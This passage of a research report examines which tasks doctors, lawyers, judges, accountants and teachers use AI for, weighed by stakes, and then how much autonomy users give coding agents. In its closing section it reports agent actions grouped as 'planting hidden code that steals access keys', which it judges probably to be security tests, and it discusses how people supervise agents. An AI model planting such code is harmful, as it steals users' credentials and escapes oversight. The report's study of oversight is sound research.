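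The RCGP's *GP Voice Survey* (2025) splits each task by where the tool came from.

| Share of GPs who use AI | Practice supplied the tool | GP obtained the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 37% | 20% |
| Administrative tasks | 25% | 19% |
| Clinical decision support | 9% | 19% |
| Professional development | 8% | 37% |

GPs used the tools they had found for themselves as commonly for decision support as for note-taking or administration. Clerical work was more common overall almost entirely because of tools that practices had supplied. A GP can ask a chatbot about a rash in a minute, but an AI scribe works best when it connects to the practice's records, and the practice decides whether to allow that. The German survey of employees could not show this split between official and unofficial use.

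Employers had offered little guidance on either kind of use. In January 2025, 85% of the GPs in Blease and colleagues' sample had not been encouraged by their employer to use generative AI, only 3% had been forbidden to use it, and 95% had received no training.

Hospitals don't always start with clerical uses of AI. The Royal College of Physicians surveyed its members in June 2025, and its *Snapshot of UK physicians artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that 42% of respondents said their organisation had AI for reading scans or pathology samples, compared with 29% for AI that writes clinic letters or notes. More respondents reported having the high-stakes tool, as the history of radiology would suggest.

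In the same survey, only 31% of the hospital doctors used AI for non-clinical tasks such as taking the minutes of a meeting, which is clerical and low-stakes. Of the 305 who answered a question about personal tools, 69% took clinical questions to their own ChatGPT or Copilot account. Even if none of the doctors who skipped that question did this, the share of all respondents would be about 36%. The response rate was only about 3%, and the doctors who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. But that should have raised both figures, so it doesn't explain why fewer doctors used AI for the non-clinical tasks.

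### Scribes and the errors in their notes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, are the most purely clerical use of AI in medicine, and they spread fast among GPs. In a January 2025 survey, about 4% of GPs named Heidi Health, the most popular scribe in Britain. That rose to 12% in August 2025 and 24% in January 2026. The surveys worded the question differently, and the last one counted anyone who had ever tried it, so the true growth was probably slower, though still rapid.

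The August figure comes from *Ambient AI in Primary Care* by Blease, Kharko and colleagues, a survey of 1,003 GPs, 141 of whom used a scribe. Of those 141, 80% spent less time on notes and 55% thought the notes were better than standard ones. But 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. Most users saw at least 26 patients a day, so that error rate would mean roughly three to eight faulty notes a day. About half of users called the errors insignificant or minor, and 20 of the 141 called them significant or critical.

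Notes that doctors write themselves contain mistakes too. The paper cites American data in which one in five patients who read their notes found a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. A scribe may therefore add few errors on balance, or even remove some. The bigger concern is that errors go uncorrected. Only 57% of users corrected them often or almost always, so some GPs leave in mistakes they have noticed. Under the earlier formula, an error is harmless once the professional has caught it, but an error left in the record can still do just as much harm.

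GPs noticed errors most often when several people were in the room (38% of users), when the patient had a complicated history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%). For these patients, a wrong note is also more likely to mislead the next doctor. A practice that tried a scribe on simple cases would learn little about how it handles hard ones. This is the problem of weakly related tasks from the section on trials, but within a single clerical task.

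Even so, only 9% of the users were very or extremely concerned about the legal risks of scribes. Consistent with the formula, doctors adopted scribes quickly because they save a lot of time on a task doctors dislike and the typical error is mild. But scribes are riskier than the word "clerical" suggests.

### Looking up the answer

Summarising research, the use that grew fastest in the AMA's surveys, is the hardest to classify as low-stakes or high-stakes. It looks clerical because it consists of finding and condensing information, but a doctor who asks which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient with a kidney infection will probably prescribe what the AI recommends. If the recommendation is wrong and the doctor doesn't notice, the harm is the same as if the doctor had asked the AI to choose the treatment.

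The AMA's list makes the problem worse, because it has a category for diagnosis and none for treatment. A doctor who asks AI how to treat a patient would probably tick "summaries of medical research and standards of care". Finding out how much of that category concerns decisions about patients requires looking at what doctors type.

The best evidence is a study of OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Researchers from Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital published the study in *JAMA* in October 2026, and Harvard Medical School summarises it in *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The researchers used a language model to sort 270 million questions that 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had asked over two and a half years. Of these, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly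 treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

Clinicians asked an average of 284 questions each, so it is very likely that most regular users have asked about treating a real patient. The 39% in the AMA's survey must therefore include a large group who use AI for high-stakes tasks, quite possibly larger than the 17% who use it for diagnosis.

The number of people using the tool each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. *Study: 556,200 Doctors Now Using AI, Often Beyond Their Expertise* (2026), a news item based on a report in the Harvard Gazette, puts the number of doctors using it at 556,200, about half of those in the country. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, contrasted this with the slow spread of electronic records. Medical search needed no subsidy because it saves doctors time from the first day and hospitals don't have to install anything. A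 tool that shows professionals its references also fits the FDA's exemption for decision support fairly well, so the need for approval probably didn't slow its spread either.

Medical search is also high-stakes work that suits AI under the formula from the section on errors. Reading the literature on an unfamiliar treatment can take an hour, while opening the two or three studies an answer cites takes a few minutes.

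It is unknown how many doctors check the AI's answers. The study found that clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, which is a reason to worry. By Bansal and colleagues' reasoning, advice is most useful there, but a cardiologist reading about a skin disease is also less likely than a dermatologist to notice that the answer has left out the usual treatment. The number of questions doesn't show whether the benefit outweighs the danger, and the study did not address how AI affects patients.

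These data come from one company's records, and *JAMA*'s publisher has an agreement to supply that company with articles. But outside researchers analysed the data with federal funding, which makes them a better guide than what companies publish about themselves. O'Reilly repeats OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of American doctors use its tool every day. That is probably too high, because only 39% of doctors in the AMA's survey a few weeks earlier reported using AI for research summaries at all, unless many counted such questions as a different use.

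*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of doctors used AI daily and were moving beyond administrative work to literature searches and other decision support. This shift is consistent with the independent studies, but the share of doctors using AI daily is less certain because Doximity, which published the survey, offers doctors AI tools.

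### What doctors say about liability

In 2026 the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of doctors put them at the top. Monitoring products after release came second (3.4) and more oversight of AI devices third (3.6). More device oversight had come first in 2024, but that year's list didn't include liability rules, so the change doesn't show that doctors had become more worried about liability. In a separate question in 2024, 82% said it was important that they not be liable for an AI's errors.

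British GPs gave similar answers in the RCGP survey. When asked which three factors most affected their decisions about AI, 47% included liability and regulatory clarity, and 43% included reassurance about accuracy. More were concerned about liability (86%) than about clinical errors or misdiagnosis (78%). This fits the earlier point that professionals weigh their own losses.

Of the GPs who did not use AI, 61% were very concerned about liability, compared with 43% of those who used their own tools and 37% of those who used tools chosen by their practice. Concern about liability may have deterred some GPs from using AI, or using it may have reduced users' concern. Those using their practice's tools may have been the least concerned because they expected the practice to share the blame.

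None of these answers is about a specific task, so they can't show that liability discourages doctors from using AI for diagnosis more than for notes. They do suggest that legal uncertainty discourages doctors from starting to use AI. Doctors who already use it seem to tolerate that uncertainty, since about 80% of GPs who used AI still had concerns about liability.

Colleagues seem to influence doctors less than neighbours influenced the Iowa corn farmers. In the AMA's 2026 survey, only 44% of doctors thought it important that other doctors they knew used a tool, while 88% wanted a trusted body to validate it. But people may underestimate how much their peers influence them, and hardly any of the chatbots these doctors use for clinical questions have been validated in that way.

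### The four tests in medicine

Whether doctors use AI more for low-stakes tasks than for high-stakes ones depends on the measure. In both countries, more doctors use AI for notes than for diagnosis. But even more American doctors use it to look up research, and much of that is high-stakes. Measured by how often doctors use AI each day, notes almost certainly exceed decisions. A GP who sees 26 patients a day and uses an AI scribe produces 284 notes in about 11 working days, which equals the average number of questions that OpenEvidence's users asked over the whole study period. That average understates current use because many of the users joined late.

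Whether doctors took up AI for notes before diagnosis depends on what share of doctors counts as adoption. When the AMA first asked in 2023, a tenth of American doctors were already using AI for notes and a tenth for diagnosis. Among British GPs, the two uses were level in early 2024, and both passed a tenth at some point in 2025. Neither country's data shows a long lag between the two uses at the start, though surveys a year apart can't detect a lag of a few months. In the American data, notes have since reached a quarter of doctors, and diagnosis has not. Research summaries started behind both, at 6%, and overtook them.

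None of these surveys followed the same doctors over time, so they can't directly test whether doctors moved from using AI for notes to using it for diagnosis. There is some indirect evidence against a gradual move. If doctors usually needed experience with clerical tasks first, the many new users in 2025 should have lowered the share of AI-using GPs who consult it on diagnosis, but that share went from 27% to 28%. This evidence is weak, because better models could have cancelled out such a fall.

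The average American doctor reported 1.1 uses of AI in 2023 and 2.3 in 2026. Dividing by the share who used AI at all gives about 2.9 uses per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from new users who took up AI for several tasks within the same two and a half years, and much less came from existing users adding one task after another.

In the AMA's figures, the gap between notes and diagnosis grew from 2 percentage points to 9 and then to 11. A widening gap alone doesn't count against the forecast, as the S-curves in the first section showed. Diagnosis has stopped falling behind in proportional terms. Its share rose by about 42% between the last two surveys, from 12% to 17%, compared with 33% for notes. With three surveys and rounded percentages, the difference between those growth rates is well within the margin of error.

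## What other professions use AI for

Medicine has stricter rules than most professions, and its mistakes are more dangerous, so lawyers, accountants and teachers may not adopt AI for tasks in the same order as doctors. The widest comparison comes from the survey of American workers by Bick and colleagues, whose tests for spillover this report discussed earlier.

### How the survey asks about tasks

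The survey covers the ten most important activities in each worker's occupation. The software picks these from about 2,000 in O*NET after the worker types in a job title. If 100 people say they prepare research reports and 61 of them regularly use AI for it, the task's adoption rate is 61%. The level test requires rates of this kind.

By the last round, in May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. More than four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about 43% of tasks did. Reading documents for technical information had the highest rate, 61.3%, just ahead of preparing research reports.

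The ten-activity limit matters for the forecast because small chores such as formatting minutes may not be among a lawyer's or a surgeon's ten most important activities. If professionals use AI mainly for chores, the survey will miss much of that use. People also can't report AI they haven't noticed, such as writing suggestions built into an email program. Some of the published rates come from as few as 20 people, and with a sample that small, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 80%.

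### Clerical workers use AI less than their bosses

If AI use started with clerical work wherever people do it, clerks should be among the heaviest users. The table compares the share of workers in each occupation who use AI for any part of their job with the share an exposure score predicts. The score, which other researchers published in 2024, is based on whether a language model could at least double a person's productivity on each of the occupation's tasks.

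| Occupation | Use AI at work | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Chief executives are ten times as likely as receptionists to use AI, although the score predicts about the same rate for both. This counts against the idea that clerical occupations adopt AI first. It doesn't refute the forecast about professionals, because chief executives could be using AI only for memos.

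Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker computer skills, less reason to experiment, and employers who fix their procedures and restrict the use of confidential data. The weaker incentive to experiment seems especially important, because a chief executive who saves an hour can spend it on something else, while a receptionist still has to stay at the desk until closing time. In terms of the earlier formula, the employer gets the time saved, but the receptionist takes the blame for a wrong booking.

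Evidence from Denmark also suggests that employers influence whether workers use AI. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* summarises surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect. About 41% of workers used chatbots where the employer had done nothing about them, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and offered training. Employers probably made more effort where staff were already keen, so the policies may not have caused all the difference. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, also notes that adoption varies widely among occupations that look equally suited to AI.

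The survey may also understate how much clerical work AI does, because it counts only people who use AI and misses work that AI does in their place. If a clinic installs an automated phone line that books appointments, its receptionist may have one task fewer without using AI. Some clerical work could therefore be delegated to AI without clerks ever adopting it themselves.

### Serious medical tasks lag as well

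The same comparison for single tasks gives more support to the idea that stakes matter.

| Task | Use AI for it | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate patients' or clients' conditions or treatments | 4.2% | 17.9% |
| Prescribe medical treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Order medical tests or procedures | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Prepare health or medical documents | 14.6% | 27.8% |
| Obtain formal documentation or authorisation | 45.5% | 9.3% |
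| Research laws, precedents or other legal data | 50.1% | 27.8% |

Workers use AI for prescribing about a fifth as often as predicted, and for evaluating patients or clients about a quarter as often. They use it for medical paperwork and ordering tests about half as often as predicted. Privacy rules and hospital software affect all four tasks, so the medical setting probably accounts for part of the shortfall in prescribing, and fear of a grave mistake for some of the rest.

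The low figures also seem inconsistent with the doctors' surveys, in which 17% used AI for diagnosis and many more used it to look up treatments. This may be partly because nurses and therapists evaluate patients too, and because this survey measures regular use. Doctors may also count looking up a dose as research, as they probably did in the AMA's survey.

Stakes are a weaker explanation for AI use in legal research. A lawyer who misses a precedent can lose the case, yet half of the people who do legal research use AI for it. The exposure score predicts the same rate for legal research as for ordering medical tests, but people use AI for legal research three and a half times as often. This fits the formula from the section on errors. Legal research takes hours and its citations are quick to check, while a doctor can order a test in seconds, so AI can save almost no time there.

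Bick and colleagues' model reconciles the two patterns by separating barriers for tasks from barriers for workers. Prescribing has a high task barrier because the prescriber is legally responsible and has to work inside the hospital's systems. Receptionists seem to have high personal barriers, so they rarely use AI even for easy tasks. Not all clerical tasks lag, since people use AI for obtaining documents and authorisations about five times as often as predicted. The worker's occupation explains slightly more of the variation in AI use on a given task (11.1%) than the task itself does (10.7%).

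AI use is therefore highest among people who can choose their own tools, spend a lot of time reading, writing or analysing, and can check the result quickly. Much of that work is consequential. High stakes seem to deter people mostly from using AI for the last step, such as signing, ordering or prescribing, and much less from using it for the reading and analysis beforehand.

This interpretation comes from tables that list only the ten largest prediction errors in each direction, and the researchers did not rate the stakes of any task. The predictions may also be out of date, because the exposure scores reflect what GPT-4 could do. Bick and colleagues cite work showing that the same method gives notably different scores with newer models.

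### Why chat logs give a different picture

Occupations rank very differently in AI companies' records of what people type than in the workers' survey. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 and gave each occupation an "AI applicability score". Office and administrative support was among the highest-scoring groups, although several of its occupations are near the bottom of the workers' survey.

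The score reflects whether people in any occupation successfully use Copilot for the activities that make up a job, not how many clerks use AI. It averages a measure of what the user is trying to do with a measure of what the AI does in reply. When someone asks Copilot a question, the user gathers information and the AI provides it, as a receptionist would. Clerical jobs can score highly because AI does similar work for other people.

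A deeper problem is that the researchers didn't know the users' occupations. O*NET describes most activities by their purpose, such as preparing legal documents, but a conversation often contains only a paragraph and a request to improve it. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to see what difference this makes. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of use in the OpenAI data, but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Other workers who edit do so as part of another task.

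The error is worse for anyone trying to measure stakes. A lawyer's settlement letter and a sports club's newsletter can both be classified as editing, although a mistake in the letter may cost a client thousands of dollars.

Use is also concentrated in far fewer categories in the logs than in the survey. The largest category accounts for between 15% and 23% of each company's total, compared with 4.1% in the survey. The correlation between the survey's task shares and those in the logs ranges from 0.10 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The three companies' logs agree with each other hardly any better, at 0.08 to 0.38, so the mismatch can't be explained simply by an unusual survey.

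Even perfect classification would not turn chat shares into adoption rates. Bick and colleagues show that, for any two tasks *t* and *s*,

$$\frac{c_t}{c_s} = \frac{n_t}{n_s} \times \frac{\omega_t}{\omega_s} \times \frac{a_t}{a_s}$$

where *c* is a task's share of chats, *n* is the number of chats people need each time they use AI for it, ω is the task's share of all work, and *a* is the adoption rate. As an invented example, suppose that letters make up 20% of work in a law firm, that 30% of the people who write them use AI, and that each letter takes one chat. Advice makes up 2% of the work, 60% of those who give it use AI, and each piece of advice takes two chats. Letters would then generate two and a half times as many chats as advice, even though people are twice as likely to use AI when they give advice.

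The OpenAI and Anthropic data in this comparison also leave out employers' accounts, where a careful firm would keep its confidential work. Logs are still better evidence than surveys of how much people let AI work alone, because few people could recall that accurately.

### What firms say they use AI for

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in a regular survey of businesses. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it added questions about 15 business functions, including finance, human resources, marketing, and research and development, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026). About 117,000 businesses answered, or one in ten of those asked.

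*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function. Of those firms, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. Distribution, production and sourcing came last. Strategy is among the business functions that rely most on judgement, so its second place fits poorly with a forecast that AI use starts with clerical work.

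But these figures are for business functions, not tasks, and a manager who uses AI for strategy may be asking whether to close a factory or tidying the slides that announce the decision. Answers to the survey's separate question about workers' tasks suggest that a lot of the use is closer to tidying slides, since writing or editing came first (85%), followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). The figures for functions also cover all firms that use AI, including those that lack a particular department. Almost every firm has to sell something, but many small ones have no human resources staff, so AI may be more common in human resources than the figures suggest.

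The supplement also gives a rough measure of unofficial use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, staff used AI although the firm did not use it in any business function.

The Census series can't yet show which functions are growing. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve's figures imply that about 10% of firms used AI shortly before the change and about 18% at the end of the year. The broader question probably accounts for most of that increase.

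### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, has surveyed its members about AI for several years. According to LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025), the share of lawyers using AI tools rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, in a survey of 512 lawyers in private practice. In 2024, lawyers used "legal analytics" for research (35%), planning case strategy (23%), understanding judges (17%) and predicting outcomes (13%).

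These look like high-stakes uses, but some may not involve AI. The survey never defines AI, and more lawyers reported using analytics for research than reported using AI at all. Either the two questions cover different technologies or their results are based on different groups of lawyers. The survey also has no task figures for 2023, so it can't show which uses grew.

Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to lawyers and tax software to accountants, has published figures for two years on the tasks professionals use AI for. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025) and Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) give the share of legal professionals using generative AI who use it for each task.

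| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 74% | 80% |
| Document review | 77% | 74% |
| Document summaries | 74% | 73% |

Over the same year, the share of respondents in all professions whose organisations used generative AI rose from 22% to 40%. AI use for all three tasks must therefore have grown among lawyers as a whole, but only its use for research grew faster than the number of users. In 2026, 59% of users drafted briefs or memos with AI, 55% drafted letters and 49% drafted contracts. The share drafting contracts was only six points lower than the share drafting letters, though a bad contract usually costs a client far more than a bad letter.

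Thomson Reuters took this survey's respondents from its own lists and kept only those who were familiar with AI, so the results reflect its customers more than lawyers in general. Because the company sells legal research, its customers are also likely to do a lot of it.

A survey by 8am, which sells law practice software, produced a different order. Lawyers mostly used AI for letters, general research and brainstorming, according to Above the Law's *Lessons From the ABA's Second Report* (2025). In an earlier industry survey, which The Akron Legal News reported, 54% of regular users drafted correspondence with AI, close to Thomson Reuters' 55%. The vendors' results are therefore similar for letters and differ mainly on research.

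ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* reports that, in 8am's surveys, the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI rose from 31% to nearly 70% in a year. Writing letters was the most common use, or close to it, both before and after that rise. If lawyers moved quickly from letters to harder work, more complex uses should have risen in the ranking by then, but a large number of new users could have hidden the change. 8am's report author, who also wrote the article in Above the Law, expects lawyers to make that move as the tools improve and worries about risk ease. She thinks small firms may fall behind because of cost rather than a lack of trust.

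Two other sources help show how common AI is in legal research. In a survey by Law360, a legal news service, 54% of lawyers used generative AI in 2025, up from 35% a year earlier, and 40% of all respondents used it for research, more than for any other task. Law360 belongs to LexisNexis, which sells research tools, but Bick and colleagues have nothing to sell. Their figure of 50.1% covers everyone who does legal research, including paralegals. Legal research, where mistakes have led to court fines, is therefore one of the most common uses of AI in law, and probably the most common.

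### Judges

Judges are a useful comparison because they do much the same research as lawyers but then decide the case. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, more than half used AI at least occasionally. Only 22.4% used it weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

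Practice Source's *Lawsites Report* lists legal research as the most common use of AI (30%), followed by document review (15.5%). While 7.3% used it to draft letters, emails or articles, only 1.8% used it to draft orders, opinions and other documents that go into the case file, and 1.8% used it to make decisions.

Letters and opinions both involve drafting, so they differ mainly in what happens if the draft is wrong. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* describes the task figures as shares of the judges who use AI, but they fit a total of about 110 judges, almost everyone who replied. On that basis, eight judges drafted letters with AI and two drafted opinions, so the comparison is fragile.

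Federal judges use AI most for research, which is consequential but easy to check, and hardly at all for rulings. American workers generally follow the same pattern. The judges may be cautious because they worry about being reversed or embarrassed, or because they believe litigants are owed a human decision. Liability can't explain their caution, since nobody can sue a federal judge for a bad ruling.

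Some judges may also not know how much AI is used in their work. Law clerks do much of the research and first drafting, and they could use a chatbot without telling the judge.

### Accountants and auditors

The same company's surveys also cover tax and accounting. The 2025 figures come from Thomson Reuters and, for bookkeeping, from Insightful Accountant's *79% of Tax and Accounting firms expect GenAI integration by 2027*. They are again percentages of generative AI users, with the same weakness as the lawyers' figures.

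| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax research | 77% | 69% |
| Tax return preparation | 63% | 53% |
| Tax advice | 62% | 53% |
| Bookkeeping | 57% | 53% |

The share of AI users doing each of the four tasks fell, but all four almost certainly became more common in the profession as a whole. New users tend to try fewer tasks, which lowers the average. The number of users had to grow by only about 19% to offset the declines, and AI use in the professions surveyed nearly doubled.

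Accountants did not use AI for bookkeeping before using it for advice. Their use of AI for advice was five points higher than for bookkeeping in 2025, and the two were equal a year later. Use for research, which informs the advice, was higher than both in each year. Bookkeeping isn't clearly a low-stakes task, though, because a wrong entry can carry through into the tax return.

Professionals' views on what AI should do follow the stakes more closely than their use of it does. In a 2024 poll that Thomson Reuters describes in its 2026 report, more than 95% thought it ethical to trust AI with basic administrative tasks, while fewer than 10% were comfortable with AI representing clients in court or making final decisions on complex matters. Views on advice fell in between, with 65% of tax and accounting professionals comfortable with AI recommending a tax strategy but only 17% of legal professionals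 comfortable with AI giving legal advice. Bad advice can be ruinous in either profession. The difference may come from the rules against practising law without a licence, or arise because an accountant can check much of a tax plan by recalculating it.

Corporate risk and fraud teams, whom Thomson Reuters surveys separately, more commonly used AI to assess and report risks (71%) than to draft letters (63%). Auditing is not among the leading uses in tax and accounting. The closest figure in Bick and colleagues' survey is for checking materials or documents for accuracy or compliance, where 7.9% of workers used AI, compared with the 27.6% predicted from the exposure score. That task covers many jobs besides auditing, but the shortfall is surprising because having AI look for errors after a person has done so should be most useful when stakes are high.

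Privacy rules may stop people from pasting clients' records into a chatbot. An AI check that finds nothing offers little assurance unless the auditor knows how often it misses problems. Some checks may also run inside accounting software without the accountant thinking of them as AI.

### Teachers

Teachers make high-stakes judgements, such as final grades, but also do a lot of lower-stakes preparation. The best evidence in these surveys on their AI use concerns special education teachers, 70.9% of whom use it, nearly twice the predicted share. Bick and colleagues attribute such high rates partly to the freedom these workers have in their jobs, and note that AI can help with lesson plans without much training. American special education teachers also write a legally required plan for each pupil, which determines what support the child receives. The 70.9% covers any use at work, so these teachers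 may be using AI mostly for worksheets or also for many of these plans.

Some teachers in the Danish surveys asked chatbots whether pupils had used AI to write their homework. The stakes were clearly higher here, because a wrong answer could lead a teacher to accuse an honest child of cheating. Teachers could not have come to this use after years of using AI for clerical work, because the task hardly existed before ChatGPT. More broadly, 35% of the new tasks that workers said chatbots had created involved reviewing AI's output or checking compliance.

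Neither source shows how many teachers use AI for each part of the job, or which uses have grown.

### The four tests outside medicine

The table applies the four tests to each profession, as far as the surveys allow.

| | Level | Timing | Spread | Closing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers** | Research leads in most surveys, letters in 8am's | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| **Judges** | Letters ahead of rulings, research ahead of both | One survey only | Can't tell | One survey only |
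| **Accountants** | Advice ahead of bookkeeping, then level | Can't tell | Can't tell | Advice was not behind |
| **Teachers** | No rates by task | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

The evidence mostly addresses the level test, and the results are mixed. The clearest support for the forecast is that judges draft few rulings with AI and that rates of AI use for prescribing and evaluating patients are low. Research is the main exception in every profession with figures for it. As with doctors' searches, whether research counts as high-stakes depends on what the professional does with the answer, which no survey covers.

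There is too little early data to tell whether accountants first used AI for bookkeeping or for advice. By the time Thomson Reuters had comparable figures, more than half of the accountants using AI already used it for bookkeeping, and more than half used it for advice. Establishing the order would require surveys from 2023 that asked about both uses.

These surveys can't show whether AI use spreads from low-stakes to high-stakes tasks, because they don't follow the same people over time or record how serious each task is. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a study of how much accuracy people want from AI, reports the same gap in its data. It recommends that future surveys record both use and perceived risk for each task, so that researchers can distinguish a surgeon's decisions from an office worker's internal messages.

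Bick and colleagues' survey provides further, indirect evidence on the closing-gap test. If the tasks for which people rarely use AI were catching up quickly, the ranking of tasks by adoption should shift from one round to the next, but it hardly did. Adoption rates in November 2025 had a correlation of 0.76 with those three months later and almost exactly the same correlation with those six months later. Chance variation in small samples probably explains most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Six months is a short time to look for such a change, since American hospitals took between one and six years to go from basic electronic records to full decision support.

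## From advice to delegation

Most surveys so far measure adoption, not delegation. How much the AI does alone is separate from how high the stakes are. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about a fatal drug interaction is only taking advice, even though the stakes are high, while an office whose software sends out meeting reminders has fully delegated a low-stakes task.

### A ladder of delegation

Researchers have proposed several scales for autonomy, meaning how much an AI system does without a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, describes a scale that adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation. The review separates autonomy from capability, which is how well a system does on tests. A very capable model has little autonomy if all it does is answer questions.

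The ladder here has five rungs, with an example of each from medicine, law and software.

| Rung | Medicine | Law | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lookup** | Finding studies on an antibiotic in pregnancy | Finding precedents | Finding out what a command does |
| **Draft** | Writing up a visit | Drafting a contract | Writing a function |
| **Recommendation** | Suggesting likely diagnoses | Suggesting whether to settle | Suggesting which of two fixes to use |
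| **Action with approval** | Renewing a prescription once a doctor agrees | Filing a document with a court once a lawyer agrees | Running a command once the developer agrees |
| **Action without approval** | Referring a patient after reading a photo of the retina | Accepting a confidentiality agreement that matches the firm's template | Changing and testing a program while the developer does something else |

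The prescription example is the first stage of Utah's pilot, and the retina example is the eye test the FDA authorised in 2018. The legal examples on the last two rungs are hypothetical.

Only the last rung is delegation as defined here. On the first three, an error does no harm until the professional acts on the answer. On the fourth, the AI prepares everything and the professional only has to approve it. A lawyer who only approves a letter may miss a flaw in its argument that she might have noticed if she had written it herself.

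Doctors and lawyers began using AI for consequential research early, but research involves the lowest level of delegation. The forecast that low-stakes tasks come first can therefore be right about delegation even if it is wrong about advice.

### How much people let a coding agent do alone

The best data on high levels of delegation come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can edit files and run commands. Originally, users had to approve each action unless they chose to approve everything automatically.

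Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares newer and more experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

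Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions is mild evidence that people who approve everything are still watching, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work, which needs more correction.

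The people at the two ends of the curve differ, so it doesn't necessarily show trust growing with experience. The curve covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such people were probably keener on the tool from the start, and the less keen had dropped out of the figures by then. Some users may also have changed the setting just because they had found out it existed.

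Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic interprets as users giving existing models more autonomy. The longest turns got somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

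### Scoring risk and autonomy

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending an email. Claude read each call, along with the instructions around it, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The risk score ranged from 1, for an action that would do no harm if it went wrong, to 10, for one that could do substantial harm. The autonomy score was low when the agent was following explicit instructions and high when it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores.

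| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The first group is probably mostly security tests. Apart from a few groups like it, hardly any actions scored high on both scales. About 80% of calls appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

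These figures fit the forecast, since agents rarely did risky things alone. But, like chat logs, they don't provide a rate for each kind of task. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Agents may have rarely handled medical records alone only because they rarely handled them at all. The sample also favours programming, because an agent that edits a file 50 times is counted 50 times.

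The scores are rough because Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, and they are better for comparing two actions than for judging one. A risk score of 2.2 seems low for trading with real money, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. The researchers' manual check found that Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved but sometimes reported a person where there was none, so 73% looks too high. A customer's staff may have reviewed the work later, though, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

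People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run). Complexity isn't the same as stakes, but this result doesn't fit the expectation that people supervise more closely as work gets more demanding. Approving every step of a long job takes too much time.

All of this comes from a single company, which sells the agents and benefits if customers feel safe giving them more freedom.

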